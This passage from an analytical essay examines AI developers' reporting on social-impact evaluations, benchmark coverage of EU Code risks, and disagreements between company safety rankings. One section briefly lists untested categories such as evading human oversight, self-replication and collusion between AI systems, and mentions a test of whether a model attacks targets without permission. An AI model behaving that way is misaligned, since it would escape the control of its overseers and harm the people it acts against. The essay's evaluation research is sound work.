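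| Subject | 2022 (17 models) | 2023 (38) | 2024 (74) | January–September 2025 (47) | Models with no evaluation reported, all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harm | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 67% |
| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 59% |
| Privacy | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 83% |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 92% |

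(The yearly averages combine Reuel and colleagues' quarterly ones. The two subjects left out are financial costs and differences in performance between groups. For costs, developers could also score points by reporting hardware or energy use.)

Environmental reporting fell the most. This may be partly because the mix of developers releasing models changed, since academic groups and non-profits reported environmental costs in much more detail than companies did. But Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting declined across successive models from the same developer. Meta, for example, reported detailed bias results for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned such evaluations only vaguely for its most recent release. Reporting at Google and Anthropic declined similarly.

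A separate study, with one author in common, found a similar decline at AI21 Labs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. It found that AI21 Labs disclosed its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The company had already published these figures once, so it probably didn't stop because it lacked a method.

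Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the political climate led the company to downplay it. The same person said that evaluations often happen only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or are legally required. Another said companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because they didn't want to look bad. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but they suggest that a company can stop reporting on a subject even if it is still in a framework.

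One interviewee said that companies focus on toxic content because it is part of their model of corporate risk, whereas bias is less connected to their reputation. This comes close to describing an effect of risk categories, but the categories are internal ones that outsiders usually can't see.

Reporting on privacy and labour, unlike reporting on environmental costs, was never good. Reuel and colleagues attribute this largely to a lack of reliable methods. Developers do have some tests for privacy, such as checking whether a model repeats personal information from its training data. The working conditions of the people who label data are harder to reduce to a score.

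### Can outside evaluators fill the gaps?

Outside researchers seem to report their evaluations in much more detail than developers do. Their evaluations scored an average of 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' own. The outside evaluations came from 248 sources published after the models' release, mostly third-party research papers and leaderboards.

This comparison exaggerates the difference in quality. A developer gets a zero for every subject it leaves out, but an outside paper seems to count only towards the subjects it evaluates. For bias, 125 of the 186 models had a score of zero at release. The average across all 186 was about 0.70, so the other 61 must have averaged about 2.1:

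0.70 × 186 / 61 ≈ 2.1

Developers therefore get low scores on bias mainly because most of them report nothing. Those that do report something usually give an actual result.

Outsiders also can't measure every harm. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, but Reuel and colleagues found no outside evaluations of data and moderation labour. To estimate a model's emissions, researchers need to know how much computing power the developer used and where its data centres are. If a developer stops publishing this information, outside estimates also become less accurate.

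### Benchmark questions and the EU Code

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared popular benchmarks with the lists in the EU Code of Practice. The Code names 13 model capabilities and nine "propensities", or behavioural tendencies, that can be sources of systemic risk. The researchers matched benchmark questions to these as follows:

1. They read public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies reported.
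2. They chose five of those benchmarks and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions.
3. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities that each one tested.
4. The researchers compared three AI models with the experts, then used the best one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection.

The results were extremely uneven:

| Capability or propensity in the Code | Matching questions |
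|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight; self-replication or self-improvement; automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems; conflict with other AI systems | 0 |

The benchmarks had more than 3,000 times as many questions about bias as about CBRN, even though CBRN is one of the Code's four specified risks and discrimination isn't. Nearly all the bias questions came from one benchmark, BBQ. The Code can't have caused this pattern, because researchers wrote BBQ and most of the other benchmarks years before the Code existed.

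#### How much of the gap is real?

The choice of benchmarks created some of the gaps. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests because they saw little direct relevance to safety. But OpenAI uses a bug-fixing test as evidence about AI self-improvement, so a broader collection might have included a score for automated AI research. Prandi and colleagues also found, in their review of company documents, that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but these aren't among the six benchmarks. They acknowledge that they didn't cover specialised or confidential tests, including those by METR and Apollo Research.

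Some of the labels are doubtful too. Gemini labeled about 1,850 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as testing a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, which is hard to believe because the exam is made up of very difficult academic questions. Gemini's labels agreed well with the experts' overall, but only 30 of the questions the experts checked came from this exam, so even serious mislabeling of it would have had little effect on the overall agreement.

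There are also reasons to be cautious about the large numbers. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, contributes 115,700 questions, but about 100,000 of these appear to be practice questions distributed with the benchmark. The actual test has only about 14,000. Gemini usually labelled a factual question as a test of hallucination because a model could answer it wrongly. A model that doesn't know a date would fail such a question in the same way as one that invents a source.

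The zeros for evading oversight and self-replication are more convincing. Both are hard to test with exam questions because the model needs an environment to act in, which limits what a count of questions can show. For example, OpenAI's planted-flag test measures whether a model attacks something it has no permission to attack, but it would add very little to a total of 194,955 questions.

#### Two answers about manipulation

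Prandi and colleagues also estimated how well the benchmarks cover each of the Code's four specified risks. The Code doesn't say which capabilities and propensities belong to which risk, so they had to assign them themselves. How they did so greatly affects the coverage estimate for harmful manipulation.

The researchers included questions about hallucination, bias, multimodality and misalignment in their count for manipulation. This gave 171,846 questions, or 88% of the collection, and they concluded that the industry was well equipped to measure risks related to misinformation and stereotyping. Counting only the 642 questions about manipulation, persuasion and deception lowers coverage to 0.3%, less than their figure for any of the other three risks.

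The second figure is probably closer to what regulators need. A question about whether a model associates a job with one gender provides almost no evidence about whether it could manipulate voters. The first could still help someone studying misinformation more broadly. Both figures are hard to interpret without the list of questions behind them.

### Why company rankings disagree

A company can rank near the top for its commitments on severe risks and near the bottom for its results on social risks. Stelling and colleagues, who studied commitments, found that the median company scored only 16% on risk identification, which covers known risks, the search for unknown ones and models of how harm could occur. They also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 47% for risk identification by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. Companies could therefore roughly triple the median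 by copying one another's best commitments.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and uses evidence up to June 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. One area, safety frameworks, includes risk identification, but the experts graded each area as a whole, so the index has no figure comparable to the 16%. Anthropic got the highest grade for its framework, a B-, while DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

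The institute and Reuel and colleagues rank the largest American developers very differently:

| Company | Social impact reporting, out of 3 (Reuel and colleagues) | Overall safety score, out of 4.3 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.30 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.18 | 1.32 |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 2.66 |
| xAI | 0.00 | 0.65 |

Anthropic comes first in one ranking and fourth in the other. Reuel and colleagues left out subjects such as biosecurity, so publishing weapons tests would not raise a company's score. The institute's index has several indicators for dangerous capabilities but none for environmental impact or data labour. The rankings also cover different periods. Reuel and colleagues averaged scores across all of a company's models in their sample, so Meta still benefits from the detailed environmental figures it published with older models.

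xAI comes last in both, which is stronger evidence of a gap than either score alone. The institute's reviewers also noted that xAI had published no data on AI research and development, one of the areas they expected it to test.

Old taxonomies can also influence new rankings. One of the institute's nine indicators of current harms is the AIR benchmark on Stanford's leaderboard, the test built from laws and company policies of early 2024. A company's 2026 grade therefore depends partly on which risks those documents mentioned. The institute added an indicator for military use in the same edition, so a company's grade could have changed even if its conduct hadn't.

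Scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index are also hard to compare across years. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but according to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers had updated the indicators and "raise[d] the bar" for several of them. They had also added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, but it is unclear how much of these drops came from the stricter criteria.

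Wan and colleagues found that companies generally disclose evaluations of their models' risks, while Reuel and colleagues found little disclosure. These findings may not conflict, because Wan and colleagues looked at risk in general in the flagship models of 13 prominent companies, while Reuel and colleagues looked for seven specific social impacts in a much wider sample. Both found that methods were poorly explained. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so a good score might partly reflect memorisation.

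### Could a category have caused a test?

None of these counts alone can establish whether risk frameworks change what developers measure. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU Code were slightly more transparent than those that hadn't. Signing might have made them more open, or companies that were already open might have been more willing to sign. Most of the difference came from disclosures about matters such as usage policies, which aren't evidence of new tests.

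Comparing reporting before and after a framework adds a category is better, but it can also mislead. NIST listed environmental impacts as a risk in its Generative AI Profile in July 2024. The average score for environmental reporting in Reuel and colleagues' data rose from 0.52 in the first half of that year to 0.76 in the second, then fell to 0.23 in the first nine months of 2025. The new category could therefore seem to have improved or worsened reporting, depending on whether the data end in December 2024 or September 2025.

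The average score for bias reporting rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, the same quarter in which the final EU Code left discrimination optional and the White House ordered NIST to delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion. Removing a subject from official lists is unlikely to have made developers report more about it.

The sample for that quarter contained only 11 models, so the mix of developers could explain much of the jump. Suppose one developer always scores 2 for bias and another always scores 0. If the first releases two of the 11 models in a quarter and the second releases the rest, the average is 0.36. If the first releases six of the 11 in the next quarter, the average rises to 1.09, though neither developer has changed its reporting.

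Surveys of release documents also miss what companies do afterwards. When OpenAI moved persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* to investigations of misuse, a survey of system cards would have recorded the lost tests but not the investigations. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a study of this later stage by the non-profit Partnership on AI. The group reviewed more than 150 documents to see how 13 developers share information about usage, incidents and effects on society.

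A stronger study would follow the same developers before and after a category changed, score every card by the same rules, and compare reporting on the affected subject with reporting on one whose category stayed the same. Reuel and colleagues' comparisons within companies come closest. They show that some developers reported less about bias and the environment over time, but they weren't designed to link those declines to framework changes.
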